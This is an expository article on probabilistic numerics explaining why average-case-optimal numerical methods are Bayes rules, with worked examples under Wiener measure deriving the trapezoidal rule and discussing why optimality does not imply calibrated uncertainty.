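# Average-case-optimal numerical methods as Bayes rules, and why minimal expected error is not calibrated uncertainty

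## Numerical methods as decisions made with partial information

A numerical method is a procedure for approximating a mathematical quantity, such as an integral or the solution of a differential equation, when no formula gives its exact value. Numerical analysts have traditionally judged such methods by a guaranteed bound on the error. Average-case analysis, which flourished in the 1980s, instead uses the average error over many possible problems, weighted by a probability distribution. Statisticians already had a theory of how to choose well under a probability distribution, called Bayesian decision theory. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) recounts that several researchers noted around 1970 that the two have the same mathematics. Bayesian statistics produces probabilities as well as estimates, but showing that a numerical method is optimal in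 the Bayesian sense does not show that its error bars are trustworthy.

### One integral and three function values

Suppose we want the integral of a continuous function $x$ over the interval from 0 to 1. A computer can evaluate $x$ at any point, but each evaluation is slow (perhaps $x(t)$ is the output of a long simulation), and there is time for only three. The results are $x(0)=0$, $x(1/2)=0.3$ and $x(1)=0.2$.

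The three values do not determine the integral. Add to $x$ the function $c\,\sin^2(2\pi t)$, where $c$ is any number. This function is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the data are unchanged, but the integral changes by $c/2$. With $c=2$ it rises by 1, and with $c=-200$ it falls by 100. Further evaluations do not remove the ambiguity, because the function can always have a bump between the points. Traub, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski (1984), in *When Is Nonadaptive Information as Powerful as Adaptive Information?*, call this "intrinsic uncertainty". It comes from the data, and no better way of processing the same data can remove it.

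Only further knowledge about $x$ can narrow the range. Suppose that between any two points $x$ changes by no more than the distance between them, so that $|x(s)-x(t)|\le|s-t|$ (a Lipschitz condition with constant 1). The highest function through the three data points then rises from each point at slope 1 until it meets the line of slope $-1$ that leads down to the next point. The lowest function falls at slope $-1$ and then rises at slope 1. Their integrals are 0.30 and 0.10, and every number in between is the integral of some permitted function with the same three values.

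In general, let $x$ be the unknown. The information $y(x)$ is the finite data that a method may use, here the list $(x(0),x(1/2),x(1))$. The quantity of interest $Q(x)$ is what we want to compute, here $\int_0^1 x(t)\,dt$. A numerical method $d$ is any map from data to an estimate, so its answer is $d(y(x))$. This definition deliberately omits how a computer carries out the map. Kadane and Wasilkowski (1983), in *Average Case ε-Complexity in Computer Science*, justify the omission for the simplest case by assuming that evaluating the function takes far more effort than the arithmetic that follows.

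Different maps give different answers from the same data. The trapezoidal rule joins the three points with straight lines and takes the area underneath, which is 0.200. Simpson's rule fits a parabola through them and gets 0.233. A plain average of the three values gives 0.167. Simple Monte Carlo integration takes the same kind of average over randomly placed points, and Oates and Sullivan remark that it discards the points' locations. All three answers lie between 0.10 and 0.30, so they are all consistent with the data and the Lipschitz condition.

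Other numerical tasks have the same form with a different $Q$. Sullivan (2022), in *Probability and numerics*, lists several that start from point evaluations of a function: reconstructing the whole function, locating its minimum, or solving a differential equation in which the function appears. He stresses that these problems are all deterministic. The integral above, for example, has one exact value.

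### Worst-case and average error

A good method makes $d(y(x))$ close to $Q(x)$. Since nobody knows $x$, an analyst has to sum up that closeness over many candidate functions, and there is more than one way of doing so. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bayesian numerical analysis* sets the two main ones side by side. The worst-case error over a class $F$ of functions is

$$e_{\mathrm{wor}}(d)=\sup_{x\in F}\,|Q(x)-d(y(x))|,$$

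where the supremum is, in effect, the largest error that any function in the class can cause. The choice of $F$ carries all the weight here. If $F$ contains every continuous function, the $\sin^2$ trick makes the worst-case error infinite for every method, and the comparison is empty.

For functions obeying the Lipschitz condition, the best method using $n$ evaluations is the midpoint rule, which cuts the interval into $n$ equal pieces, evaluates $x$ at the middle of each and averages the results. Its worst-case error is $1/(4n)$, a special case of a theorem that Novak, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, credits to Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin.

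No method can do better with those points. The sawtooth function that is zero at every midpoint and rises at slope 1 on either side has integral $1/(4n)$. Its mirror image below the axis has integral $-1/(4n)$ and produces the same data. Any method must therefore return the same number for both functions, so its error on at least one of them is $1/(4n)$ or more. Moving the points widens some gaps and increases the area under the sawtooth. With ten evaluations, the best error bound that any method can guarantee is therefore 0.025.

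The error can shrink faster for smoother functions. If the first $k$ derivatives are bounded, the smallest achievable worst-case error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-k}$, as Bakhvalov proved in 1959. Novak's sketch of the lower bound uses the same idea as the sawtooth. The function is a sum of $2n$ small bumps placed side by side. A method that makes $n$ evaluations can sample at most $n$ of the bumps, so flipping the sign of the others changes the integral without changing the data.

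Traub and colleagues raise the obvious complaint about this standard, which is that it may be too pessimistic. A method can perform well on almost every function in the class and still get a bad mark because of one awkward function that nobody will ever meet. Their alternative puts a probability distribution $\pi$ on the unknown and averages the error over it. In the form that Oates, Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, use, the average-case error is

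$$e_{\mathrm{avg}}(d)=\left(\int |Q(x)-d(y(x))|^p\,d\pi(x)\right)^{1/p},$$

with $p$ at least 1. The usual choice is $p=2$, which makes the error a root mean square. An average-case-optimal method is one with the smallest average-case error among all methods that use the same information.

Worst-case and average-case standards can give very different results. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for maximising a linear objective under linear constraints, takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the average number of steps grows only polynomially under distributions with natural symmetry. A similar gap appears for integrals over many variables. The computation needed in the worst case often grows very rapidly with the number of variables, but the best methods avoid this growth on average under mild conditions on $\pi$.

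These gains come with two drawbacks. A class $F$ only specifies which functions are possible, while choosing $\pi$ also requires deciding how much weight to give every set of possible functions. And the average error can be small even when the error on the particular function at hand is very large, if functions like it have little weight under $\pi$.

### A probability distribution over functions

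A probability distribution can be defined on the set of all continuous functions, as well as on numbers. The standard example is an old one, Brownian motion, which models a particle that random collisions push up and down. Each run of the model traces a continuous function of time, and the distribution of these functions is called Wiener measure. Sullivan describes it as the first thing a probabilist reaches for when asked for a random continuous function.

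Wiener measure is Gaussian, meaning that the values of $x$ at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. It is therefore determined by the mean of $x(t)$, which is 0 for every $t$, and the covariance of $x(s)$ and $x(t)$, which is $\min(s,t)$. Setting $s=t$ shows that $x(t)$ has variance $t$, so every path starts at 0 and the spread widens from there. The change $x(t)-x(s)$ has variance $s+t-2\min(s,t)=|t-s|$. Values at nearby points therefore tend to be similar, which is why three evaluations give information about the rest of the function.

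The distribution of $x$ also determines the distribution of the integral. Under Wiener measure, $\int_0^1 x(t)\,dt$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3, which is the double integral of $\min(s,t)$ over the unit square. A method that makes no evaluations and always returns 0 therefore has a root-mean-square error of about 0.58, the baseline for methods that do evaluate $x$.

Conditioning is the step that brings the data in. In words, it discards every function that disagrees with the observed values and redistributes the probability over those that remain. For a single exact value $x(s)=v$ with $s>0$, the result at any other point $t$ is

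$$x(t)\;\big|\;x(s)=v\;\;\sim\;\;N\!\left(\frac{\min(s,t)}{s}\,v,\;\; t-\frac{\min(s,t)^2}{s}\right),$$

where $N(m,w)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $w$. Suppose that the single observation is $x(1/2)=0.3$. At $t=1/2$ the formula gives mean 0.3 and variance 0, as it should, since the value there is no longer in doubt. At $t=1/4$ the mean is 0.15, halfway up the straight line from the origin to the data point, and the variance has fallen from 1/4 to 1/8. Beyond the data point the mean stays flat at 0.3 while the variance grows again, reaching 1/2 at $t=1$. With several observed values the calculation involves a matrix in place of the division by $s$, but the distribution remains normal, and so does the distribution of the integral.

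Under Wiener measure, the event that $x(1/2)$ equals exactly 0.3 has probability zero, so the textbook definition of conditional probability would divide by zero. The usual form of Bayes' theorem does not apply either, because it requires measurements with some noise, and function values have none. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) solves this by disintegration, which splits $\pi$ into a family of distributions, one for each possible data set $y$. Each distribution gives probability one to the functions that reproduce $y$, and averaging the family over the distribution of $y$ gives back $\pi$. Under weak conditions, which the usual function spaces meet, such a family exists and is unique except on a set of $y$ with probability zero.

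The distribution $\pi$ is the prior, and $\pi$ conditioned on the data is the posterior. Neither term implies that a random process produced $x$. In *Bayes-Hermite quadrature*, O'Hagan (1991) calls the function "random simply because it is numerically unknown". An analyst may know the function's formula but not its value at 0.37 until a computer evaluates it.

### Choosing an estimate

Decision theory adds a penalty for being wrong. A loss $\ell(x,a)$ is the penalty for giving the answer $a$ when the truth is $x$, and for estimating an integral a natural choice is the squared error $(a-Q(x))^2$. The Bayes risk of a method is its loss averaged over the prior and the data. When the information is exact, $x$ fixes the data, and the definition that Oates and colleagues give reduces to

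$$\mathrm{BR}(d)=\int \ell\big(x,d(y(x))\big)\,d\pi(x).$$

A Bayes rule (not to be confused with Bayes' theorem) is a method with the smallest possible Bayes risk. A Bayes act is the answer $a$ that minimises the expected loss under the posterior for one observed data set.

An example with only four possible functions illustrates all of these. The unknown function is either flat or cupped, at one of two heights, and the method's only information is the function's value at the midpoint, $x(1/2)$.

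| Function $x(t)$ | $x(1/2)$ | Integral | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $12(t-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $1+12(t-\tfrac12)^2$ | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the evaluation returns 0, only the first two functions remain possible, and their prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. Under squared loss, the answer $a$ has expected loss $0.8a^2+0.2(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at the posterior mean, $a=0.2$. If the evaluation returns 1, the same calculation gives 1.4. These two answers make up the Bayes rule. Their expected losses are 0.16 and 0.24, and each result has probability one half, so the Bayes risk is 0.20. Without the evaluation, the best single answer would be 0.8, with a risk of 0.56.

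An analyst who wanted to minimize the worst-case error would answer 0.5 and 1.5 instead. The error would then be exactly 0.5 whichever function is true, and the average squared error would be 0.25. The Bayes rule has a lower average squared error, but it misses by 0.8 if the truth is the low cupped function. If the four functions had equal prior probabilities, the posterior means would also be 0.5 and 1.5, so the two rules would agree.

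A Bayes rule depends on the loss as well as the prior. Under the absolute error $|a-Q(x)|$, the Bayes acts become the posterior medians, 0 and 1. Their Bayes risk under this loss is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the answers 0.2 and 1.4. A claim that a method is a Bayes rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the prior and the loss.

Kadane and Wasilkowski matched these terms to those of numerical analysis, pairing the decision function with the algorithm and the loss with the algorithm's error. This raises the questions of when the method with the smallest average error is a Bayes rule, and whether knowing that it is one tells a user how far to trust its answer. The small example gives some reason to doubt that it does. When the observed value is 0, the optimal answer under squared loss is 0.2, but none of the four functions has that integral. A user who wants to know how wrong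 the answer might be needs stated probabilities that match how often errors of a given size occur. Statisticians call this property calibration, and the definition of a Bayes rule does not include it.

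## Why the best method on average is a Bayes rule

In 1983 Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and Grzegorz Wasilkowski, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote a short report that matched average-case analysis to Bayesian decision theory term by term. It was published in 1985. Wasilkowski worked on ε-complexity, the study of the least computation needed to bring a method's error down to a chosen level ε. Kadane and Wasilkowski showed that this field's formulas for average error have the same form as the formulas Bayesian statisticians use to plan experiments.

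Kimeldorf and Wahba, Parzen, and Larkin had already noticed the link in 1970, according to Oates and Sullivan. The 1983 report turned it into an explicit correspondence that covers the choice of data as well as the choice of method.

| Average-case analysis | Bayesian decision theory | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Problem element | Parameter | $x$ |
| Averaging measure | Prior | $\pi$ |
| Information | Experiment | the map $y$ |
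| Information value | Data | $y(x)$ |
| Algorithm | Decision function | $d$ |
| Algorithm error | Loss | $\ell(x,a)=\lVert Q(x)-a\rVert^2$ |
| Conditional measure | Posterior | $\pi(\cdot\mid y)$ |
| Squared radius of information | Bayes risk of the experiment | $r^2$ |

Kadane and Wasilkowski's table has no row for the prior, but it lists the posterior and the distribution of the data, which together determine the prior.

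Evaluating a function at three points counts as an experiment because it reveals something about an unknown, and choosing the points is experimental design. The radius of information is the smallest error any method can achieve with that information. The name comes from worst-case analysis. In the Lipschitz example above, the integral could lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, so the smallest error a method could guarantee was the interval's radius, 0.10. In average-case analysis, the radius is the smallest root-mean-square error, and its square is the Bayes risk of the best rule.

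### Minimising for one data set at a time

A Bayesian decision problem can be posed in two forms, which Kadane and Wasilkowski take from a 1971 review by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the normal form, the statistician chooses a complete decision function before seeing any data, to minimise the loss averaged over everything that might happen. In the extensive form, the statistician waits for the data and then chooses a single answer. Average-case analysis corresponds to the normal form because it evaluates a whole method in advance. Both forms provably lead to the same method, so the best method on average is a Bayes rule.

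Let $\nu$ be the distribution of the data when $x$ has distribution $\pi$. The average loss of a method $d$ is

$$\int \ell\big(x,d(y(x))\big)\,d\pi(x)=\int\left(\int \ell\big(x,d(y)\big)\,d\pi(x\mid y)\right)d\nu(y).$$

Disintegration justifies averaging in these two stages. All the functions in the inner integral produce the same data $y$, so the method gives them all the same answer $d(y)$. Now write

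$$\rho(a\mid y)=\int \ell(x,a)\,d\pi(x\mid y)$$

for the posterior expected loss of the answer $a$. The right-hand side above is the average of $\rho(d(y)\mid y)$ over the data.

A method may give any answer to any data set, and its answer to one puts no limit on its answer to another. The average is therefore smallest when $\rho(d(y)\mid y)$ is as small as possible for each $y$ separately. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the smallest value of $\rho(a\mid y)$ over all answers $a$, then every method satisfies

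$$\mathrm{BR}(d)\;\ge\;\int\rho^*(y)\,d\nu(y),$$

and a method that returns a Bayes act for every data set attains this bound. Such a method is a Bayes rule.

Oates and colleagues also prove the converse. If $d$ is a Bayes rule with finite risk, the difference $\rho(d(y)\mid y)-\rho^*(y)$ is never negative and its average over the data is zero, so it must be zero except on a set of probability zero. Therefore $d$ returns a Bayes act for almost every data set.

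The argument does not need $\pi$ to be Gaussian or $Q$ to be linear. Wasilkowski's *Local Average Error* (1983) used the same device, the average error for one fixed data set, to find optimal methods for nonlinear problems and arbitrary probability distributions. The result also makes computation easier, because a user who already has the data only needs to find the best answer for that data, rather than search over all possible maps from data to answers.

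The exception for sets of probability zero matters in practice. Under Wiener measure, a method that returns a million when $x(1/2)$ is exactly 0.3, and the Bayes act for every other value, is still average-case optimal. More seriously, this prior fixes $x(0)=0$, so if an evaluation returns $x(0)=0.1$, optimality places no restriction on the answer.

### Squared error and the posterior mean

For squared error the best answer has an explicit form. Let $m(y)$ be the posterior mean of $Q(x)$. Adding and subtracting it inside the error gives

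$$\lVert Q-d\rVert^2=\lVert Q-m\rVert^2+2\langle Q-m,\;m-d\rangle+\lVert m-d\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets are an inner product, or ordinary multiplication if $Q$ is a number. Once the data are fixed, $m-d$ is a constant, and $Q-m$ has posterior mean zero. The middle term therefore averages to zero, which leaves

$$E\lVert Q-d\rVert^2=E\lVert Q-m\rVert^2+E\lVert m-d\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the posterior variance averaged over the data. It is the same for every method and equals the squared radius of information. The second term is the expected squared error added by departing from the posterior mean. It is zero only when $d(y)=m(y)$ for almost every data set, so under squared error the posterior mean is essentially the only optimal method.

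Under Wiener measure with a single evaluation, $v=x(1/2)$, the posterior mean of the function rises in a straight line from 0 to $v$ and then stays flat, as in the earlier example. The area underneath is $v/4+v/2$, so the posterior mean of the integral is $0.75v$. The decomposition then gives the error of any other method that uses the same evaluation.

| Method | Answer | $E(m-d)^2$ | Mean squared error | Root mean square |
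|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | $0.75v$ | 0 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| Midpoint rule | $v$ | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Ignore the data | $0$ | 0.281 | 0.333 | 0.58 |

The midpoint rule had the best guaranteed error for Lipschitz functions, but here it loses to a rule that shrinks the observed value by a quarter. The prior explains the difference, because it fixes $x(0)=0$ and the midpoint rule makes no use of that fact. (With a second evaluation at $t=1$, the posterior mean becomes the trapezoidal rule.)

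The decomposition also applies when $Q(x)$ is a vector or a whole function. Cockayne and colleagues state the theorem for any quantity of interest in an inner-product space and credit it to Kadane and Wasilkowski. This proof needs the inner product because without one there is no middle term to cancel. If we measure the error of a reconstructed function by its largest vertical gap from the truth, we can't use the expansion, and we need a separate argument to show which answer is best.

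### Absolute error and tolerances

The posterior median minimized the expected absolute error in the example with four functions, as it does for any posterior. If the analyst raises the answer $a$ by a small amount, the error grows by that amount when the truth lies below $a$ and shrinks by it when the truth lies above. Raising the answer therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the posterior probability lies above it.

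The 0–1 loss with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0 if the answer lies within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and 1 otherwise. Its average is the probability that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. The Bayes act is the centre of the interval of length $2\varepsilon$ that contains the most posterior probability. If the posterior has a smooth density with a single peak, this centre approaches the peak as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

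In the example with four functions, given an observed value of 0, the integral was 0 with posterior probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best answer is 0, which fails with probability 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.5, the answer 0.5 never fails, because it is within tolerance of both possible integrals. The analyst who minimised the worst-case error gave this answer. It was suboptimal under squared loss, but under the loss with tolerance 0.5 it is a Bayes act for the same prior.

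These differences disappear when the posterior is normal, as it is for an integral under any Gaussian prior with exact function values. The mean, the median and the peak of a normal distribution coincide. More generally, suppose that the posterior is symmetric about $m$ and that the loss is a convex, symmetric function $L$ of the error. By symmetry the answers $a$ and $2m-a$ have the same expected loss. Their midpoint is $m$, and convexity gives

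$$E\,L(Q-m)\le \tfrac12 E\,L(Q-a)+\tfrac12 E\,L\big(Q-(2m-a)\big)=E\,L(Q-a).$$

The posterior mean is therefore optimal for all such losses. The 0–1 loss is not convex, but Oates and colleagues note that the mean of a normal posterior is a Bayes act for it too.

### Why randomness does not help

Monte Carlo methods choose their points or their answers at random, but a random method cannot have a lower Bayes risk than every deterministic method. Suppose that a random method draws an index $s$ independently of $x$ and then applies the deterministic method $d_s$. Its Bayes risk is the average of $\mathrm{BR}(d_s)$ over the draw. An average cannot be lower than all of the numbers in it, so at least one $d_s$ has a Bayes risk no higher than that of the random method. Cockayne and colleagues use the resulting fact that if any Bayes rule exists, even a random one, then some deterministic method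 is a Bayes rule.

Under squared error, randomizing an estimate makes it worse, because adding independent noise with mean zero and variance $w$ raises its mean squared error by exactly $w$.

The argument needs a fixed distribution $\pi$. *Can noise have power?* reproduces a reply in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point and contrasts it with a worst-case problem where randomness helps a great deal. Suppose that either one third or two thirds of 300 bits are ones, and we want to know which. The first 200 bits a deterministic strategy reads may be 100 ones and 100 zeros, which fits both possibilities, so in the worst case it must read 201 bits. A random strategy can draw 25 bits with replacement and take a majority vote. It is wrong about 4% of the time, however the bits are arranged, and it would need no more draws for a million bits.

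Random sampling loses this advantage once there is a probability distribution over the arrangements. The 4% is then an average over the possible lists of 25 positions, so at least one fixed list has an average error rate that is no higher. Random sampling protects against an arrangement that an adversary has chosen to defeat the strategy, but average-case analysis has no adversary.

### Conditions for the equivalence

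The proof holds only if the numerical analyst and the statistician are solving the same problem. They must compare methods that use the same information, because a rule that is optimal among methods using ten function values can have a larger average error than one that also uses derivatives. The analyst's averaging measure must also be the statistician's prior. Otherwise, the posterior mean under that prior need not minimise the analyst's average error.

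The loss must be the error that the analyst averages. Oates and colleagues state this condition as $\ell(x,a)=\lVert Q(x)-a\rVert^p$, with answers drawn from the same space as the quantity of interest. The average-case error is then the $p$-th root of the Bayes risk, so the same method minimizes both. The set of permitted answers can matter even in small problems. In the example with four functions, if the analyst had to name a possible value of the integral, the best answers under squared loss would be 0 and 1 instead of 0.2 and 1.4, and the Bayes risk would rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

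The last condition is that the data are exact. Bayesian decision theory allows noisy measurements, but the average-case error as defined above has no term for noise. The proof still applies to noisy data if the analyst treats the noise as part of the unknown, because the data are then an exact function of the enlarged unknown.

The argument also assumes that a best answer exists and that at least one method has finite average error. Otherwise, there may be no optimal method to identify with a Bayes rule, or every method may be equally bad because its average error is infinite.

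### Three ways of counting the cost

The methods compared so far all use the same data, so the work of obtaining the data has not mattered. In the study of ε-complexity, one looks for the method that needs the least work to achieve an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the answer depends on how one measures work. Kadane and Wasilkowski distinguish three cases.

Case C is the simplest case mentioned earlier, in which computing effort is measured only in function evaluations and the method makes a fixed number of them, $n$. The task is to find the smallest $n$ for which well-chosen information has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$, and to apply the optimal method to that information. The dictionary above is for this case. For integration under Wiener measure, a formula that Cockayne and colleagues quote gives root-mean-square errors of 0.115, 0.082, 0.064 and 0.052 for two, three,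 four and five evaluations at the best points, so an average error of at most 0.1 requires three evaluations.

Case B measures the cost by its average over $\pi$. It differs from Case C when the amount of work depends on the function, as it does for a root-finding method that stops once it has located the root closely enough. Analysts in this field keep error and cost separate, by fixing the permitted error and then minimising the cost. Kadane and Wasilkowski suggest that a Bayesian might prefer to put both into the loss, for example as

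$$\text{loss}=\text{squared error}+\lambda\times\text{cost},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of computation on the scale of the error. The average of this loss is the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the average cost, so Case B has a Bayesian formulation.

Case A combines the average error with the largest cost that any function can cause. In Kadane and Wasilkowski's words, it "appears not to have a correspondence with Bayesian statistics". They give no proof, but the obstacle is that a Bayesian evaluates a method by its expected loss, which weights each function by its probability, while a maximum ignores those weights. Consider a root-finder that takes ten steps on almost every function but a million steps on a few functions with total probability one in a million. It takes about eleven steps on average, but its cost in Case A is a million steps, and would still be a million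 if the difficult functions were a thousand times rarer.

If a method always makes the same evaluations and then does the same arithmetic, its maximum and average workloads are equal. The distinction between Cases A and B therefore matters only for methods whose workload varies between functions.

### Fixing a probability of success

A method can meet a target for average error and still exceed it for many functions. The three-evaluation method above has a root-mean-square error of 0.082, which meets the target of 0.1. But its error is normally distributed under the prior and exceeds 0.1 for 23% of the functions drawn from Wiener measure. A user might instead require the error to be at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $p$, and minimize the average amount of computation subject to that requirement.

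Kadane and Wasilkowski report work by Wasilkowski on this model, in which the user may choose both the information and the algorithm at random. For many problems the best choice is random. They say this is contrary to Bayesian decision theory, and it also seems to contradict the argument that a mixture can never beat its best component.

A small calculation resolves the conflict. Suppose a user integrates a function drawn from Wiener measure and requires an error of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. The best method with four evaluations succeeds with probability 0.881, and the best with five succeeds with probability 0.943. If the number of evaluations must be fixed in advance, the user needs five. A user who may randomise can meet the requirement by making five evaluations 31% of the time and four otherwise.

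| Method | Probability of success | Average evaluations | Failure probability + 0.05 × evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always four | 0.881 | 4.00 | 0.319 |
| Always five | 0.943 | 5.00 | 0.307 |
| Five on 31% of occasions, otherwise four | 0.900 | 4.31 | 0.315 |

The mixture exactly meets the requirement and uses 0.69 fewer evaluations on average. It helps because the requirement is a sharp threshold that falls between the two deterministic options, not because it is better than both of them in any absolute sense.

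The last column combines failure and the number of evaluations into a single loss, adding a penalty of 0.05 for each evaluation. The mixture's loss is the weighted average of the other two losses, so it lies between them. Five evaluations are best with this penalty, while four are best with a penalty of 0.10. At a penalty of about 0.062, four and five tie, and the mixture ties with them. No penalty makes the mixture strictly better, so the argument against randomness still holds for a single loss. It does not apply to a problem that minimises one average while holding another above a threshold.

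A deterministic method can achieve some of the same saving if the number of evaluations may depend on the data. Under a Gaussian prior, the error of the posterior mean is independent of the observed values, so a method can start with the best four points and use a late decimal digit of one observed value to decide whether to evaluate the function once more, in the middle of a gap. This meets the 0.9 requirement with 4.6 evaluations on average. Wasilkowski (1986), in *Information of varying cardinality*, proved for average error under Gaussian measures that a variable number of evaluations can be more powerful than a fixed number. He also found that the best such scheme is almost as simple as a fixed list, and gave a condition under which varying the number does not help.

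Woźniakowski (1986), in *Probabilistic Setting of Information-Based Complexity*, worked out how the two standards compare. He lets the error exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. For integration under Wiener measure, and for small $\delta$, this takes about as much computation as achieving a root-mean-square error of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

For a failure probability of 1%, the root-mean-square error must be about a third of the tolerance. The method hardly changes in form, since equally spaced points and the integral of the posterior mean are close to optimal under both standards. The main difference is the number of points needed. Woźniakowski also shows that, when $\delta$ is small, counting the largest number of evaluations instead of the average makes little difference for this problem, so varying that number can save little.

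This close relation holds because the errors are normally distributed. For an arbitrary prior with finite mean squared error, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For the method with three evaluations and a tolerance of 0.1, that bound is 68%, while the normal distribution gives 23%. A Bayes rule's average error is therefore compatible with a wide range of failure rates, even if the unknown function comes from the prior.

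## The trapezoidal rule derived from Brownian motion

The posterior mean of the integral under Wiener measure, given evaluations at 1/2 and 1, is the trapezoidal rule. The same holds for any set of nodes (evaluation points) that includes both ends of the interval, because conditioning on the function's values at the nodes splits a Brownian path into independent pieces.

Let the nodes be $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_n=1$, with spacings $h_i=t_i-t_{i-1}$. Wiener measure fixes $x(0)$ at 0, which rules out most integrands. Owhadi (2014), in *Bayesian Numerical Homogenization*, instead gives $x(0)$ a normal distribution and starts the Brownian motion from that value. Since the method evaluates $x(0)$, the spread of that distribution does not affect the answer.

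### Independent bridges

Consider one interval from $a$ to $b$, of length $h=b-a$. The chord is the straight line from $x(a)$ to $x(b)$, and the gap between the function and the chord is

$$g(t)=x(t)-x(a)-\frac{t-a}{h}\,\big(x(b)-x(a)\big).$$

The gap is zero at both ends, and between them it is independent of the data. The full change $x(b)-x(a)$ has variance $h$. The partial change $x(t)-x(a)$ has covariance $t-a$ with the full change, because the two share the stretch from $a$ to $t$. The term subtracted from the partial change to form the gap also has covariance $\frac{t-a}{h}\times h=t-a$ with the full change. The gap therefore has zero covariance with the full change, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent.

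Changes in a Brownian path over separate intervals are also independent, so $g$ is independent of the starting value and of everything the path does outside the interval. Every observed value is the starting value plus the changes over some of the intervals. Conditioning on the data therefore fixes the chord and leaves the distribution of $g$ unchanged. $g$ is called a Brownian bridge, which is a Brownian path conditioned to start and finish at zero.

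The bridge has mean zero everywhere, so the posterior mean of $x$ between two nodes is the chord. Joining the chords and integrating gives

$$E[Q(x)\mid y]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{x(t_{i-1})+x(t_i)}{2},$$

which is the trapezoidal rule. The straight lines are averages over many possible functions, and none of those functions looks like them. A typical path from the posterior is as jagged between the nodes as any other Brownian path.

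The same bridges give the error. With $s$ and $t$ measured from the left end of the interval, the covariance of the bridge is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(s),g(t)\big)=\min(s,t)-\frac{st}{h}.$$

Setting $s=t$ gives a variance of $t(h-t)/h$, which rises from zero at the nodes to $h/4$ halfway between them. The variance of the area under the bridge is the double integral of the covariance:

$$\int_0^h\!\!\int_0^h\Big(\min(s,t)-\frac{st}{h}\Big)\,ds\,dt=\frac{h^3}{3}-\frac{h^3}{4}=\frac{h^3}{12}.$$

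Bridges on different intervals are independent, so their variances add up to a posterior variance for the whole integral of

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^3.$$

Each interval's contribution to the variance is proportional to the cube of its length, so adding a node at the midpoint cuts that contribution to a quarter. With $n$ equal intervals the total variance is $1/(12n^2)$, so the standard deviation is proportional to $1/n$.

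For the three values 0, 0.3 and 0.2, the trapezoidal estimate is 0.200, with a variance of $2\times(1/2)^3/12=1/48$ and a standard deviation of 0.144. The Lipschitz condition guaranteed an error of at most 0.10 from the same values. The Brownian prior leaves more uncertainty because its paths are much rougher. Over a short distance $h$, a path typically moves by about $\sqrt h$, far more than the Lipschitz condition allows.

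### One node and an open right end

The result changes if the method does not evaluate $x$ at the right endpoint. Suppose that $x(0)=0$ is known, as under standard Wiener measure, and that the only evaluation is $v=x(2/3)$. The point $2/3$ is the best place for a single evaluation under this prior.

Left of the node, the function is a chord from 0 to $v$ plus a bridge of length 2/3. The area under the chord is $v/3$, and the area under the bridge has variance $(2/3)^3/12=2/81$.

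To the right of the node there is no second value to aim for. The function is $v$ plus a fresh Brownian path that starts at zero and is independent of everything to its left. The mean of that path is zero, so the posterior mean of $x$ stays flat at $v$ and the area underneath is another $v/3$. A free path of length $h$ has an integral with variance $h^3/3$, four times that of a bridge of the same length, because nothing pulls it back to a known value. Here that comes to $(1/3)^3/3=1/81$. Altogether,

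$$E[Q\mid v]=\tfrac23\,v,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Q\mid v)=\tfrac{2}{81}+\tfrac{1}{81}=\tfrac{1}{27}.$$

The prior variance of the integral was 1/3, so one evaluation divides the variance by nine and reduces the standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.19.

The extension is flat because, under Wiener measure, later changes are as likely to be down as up, whatever happened earlier. If $x$ has climbed from 0 to 0.6 over the first two thirds of the interval, its expected value at the right end is still 0.6, though an analyst might expect it to keep climbing and reach 0.9. Extending the line at the same slope would give the answer $0.75v$ instead of $0.667v$, and raise the mean squared error from 1/27 to 1/24.

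The answer $\tfrac23v$ is the area of a triangle and a rectangle rather than of trapezoids that end at observed values, so the derivation of the trapezoidal rule needs nodes at both ends. The known value $x(0)=0$ serves as an observation on the left. If the starting value were almost completely unknown and the first node lay inside the interval, the mean would be nearly flat to the left of that node too.

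### Poincaré and Sul'din

The idea of putting a probability distribution on a function in order to interpolate it is older than the mathematical theory of Brownian motion. In his *Calcul des Probabilités* (1896), Henri Poincaré wrote a function as a power series,

$$f(t)=A_0+A_1t+A_2t^2+\cdots,$$

and treated the coefficients as independent normal variables with mean zero. Given $n$ values of the function, he asked for its probable value at another point. Oates and Sullivan note that the normal distribution was a departure from Laplace's principle of indifference, which would have called for a uniform one. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many coefficients. Poincaré also put no restriction on the variances of his coefficients, and some choices fail the conditions that modern theory sets for a Gaussian prior.

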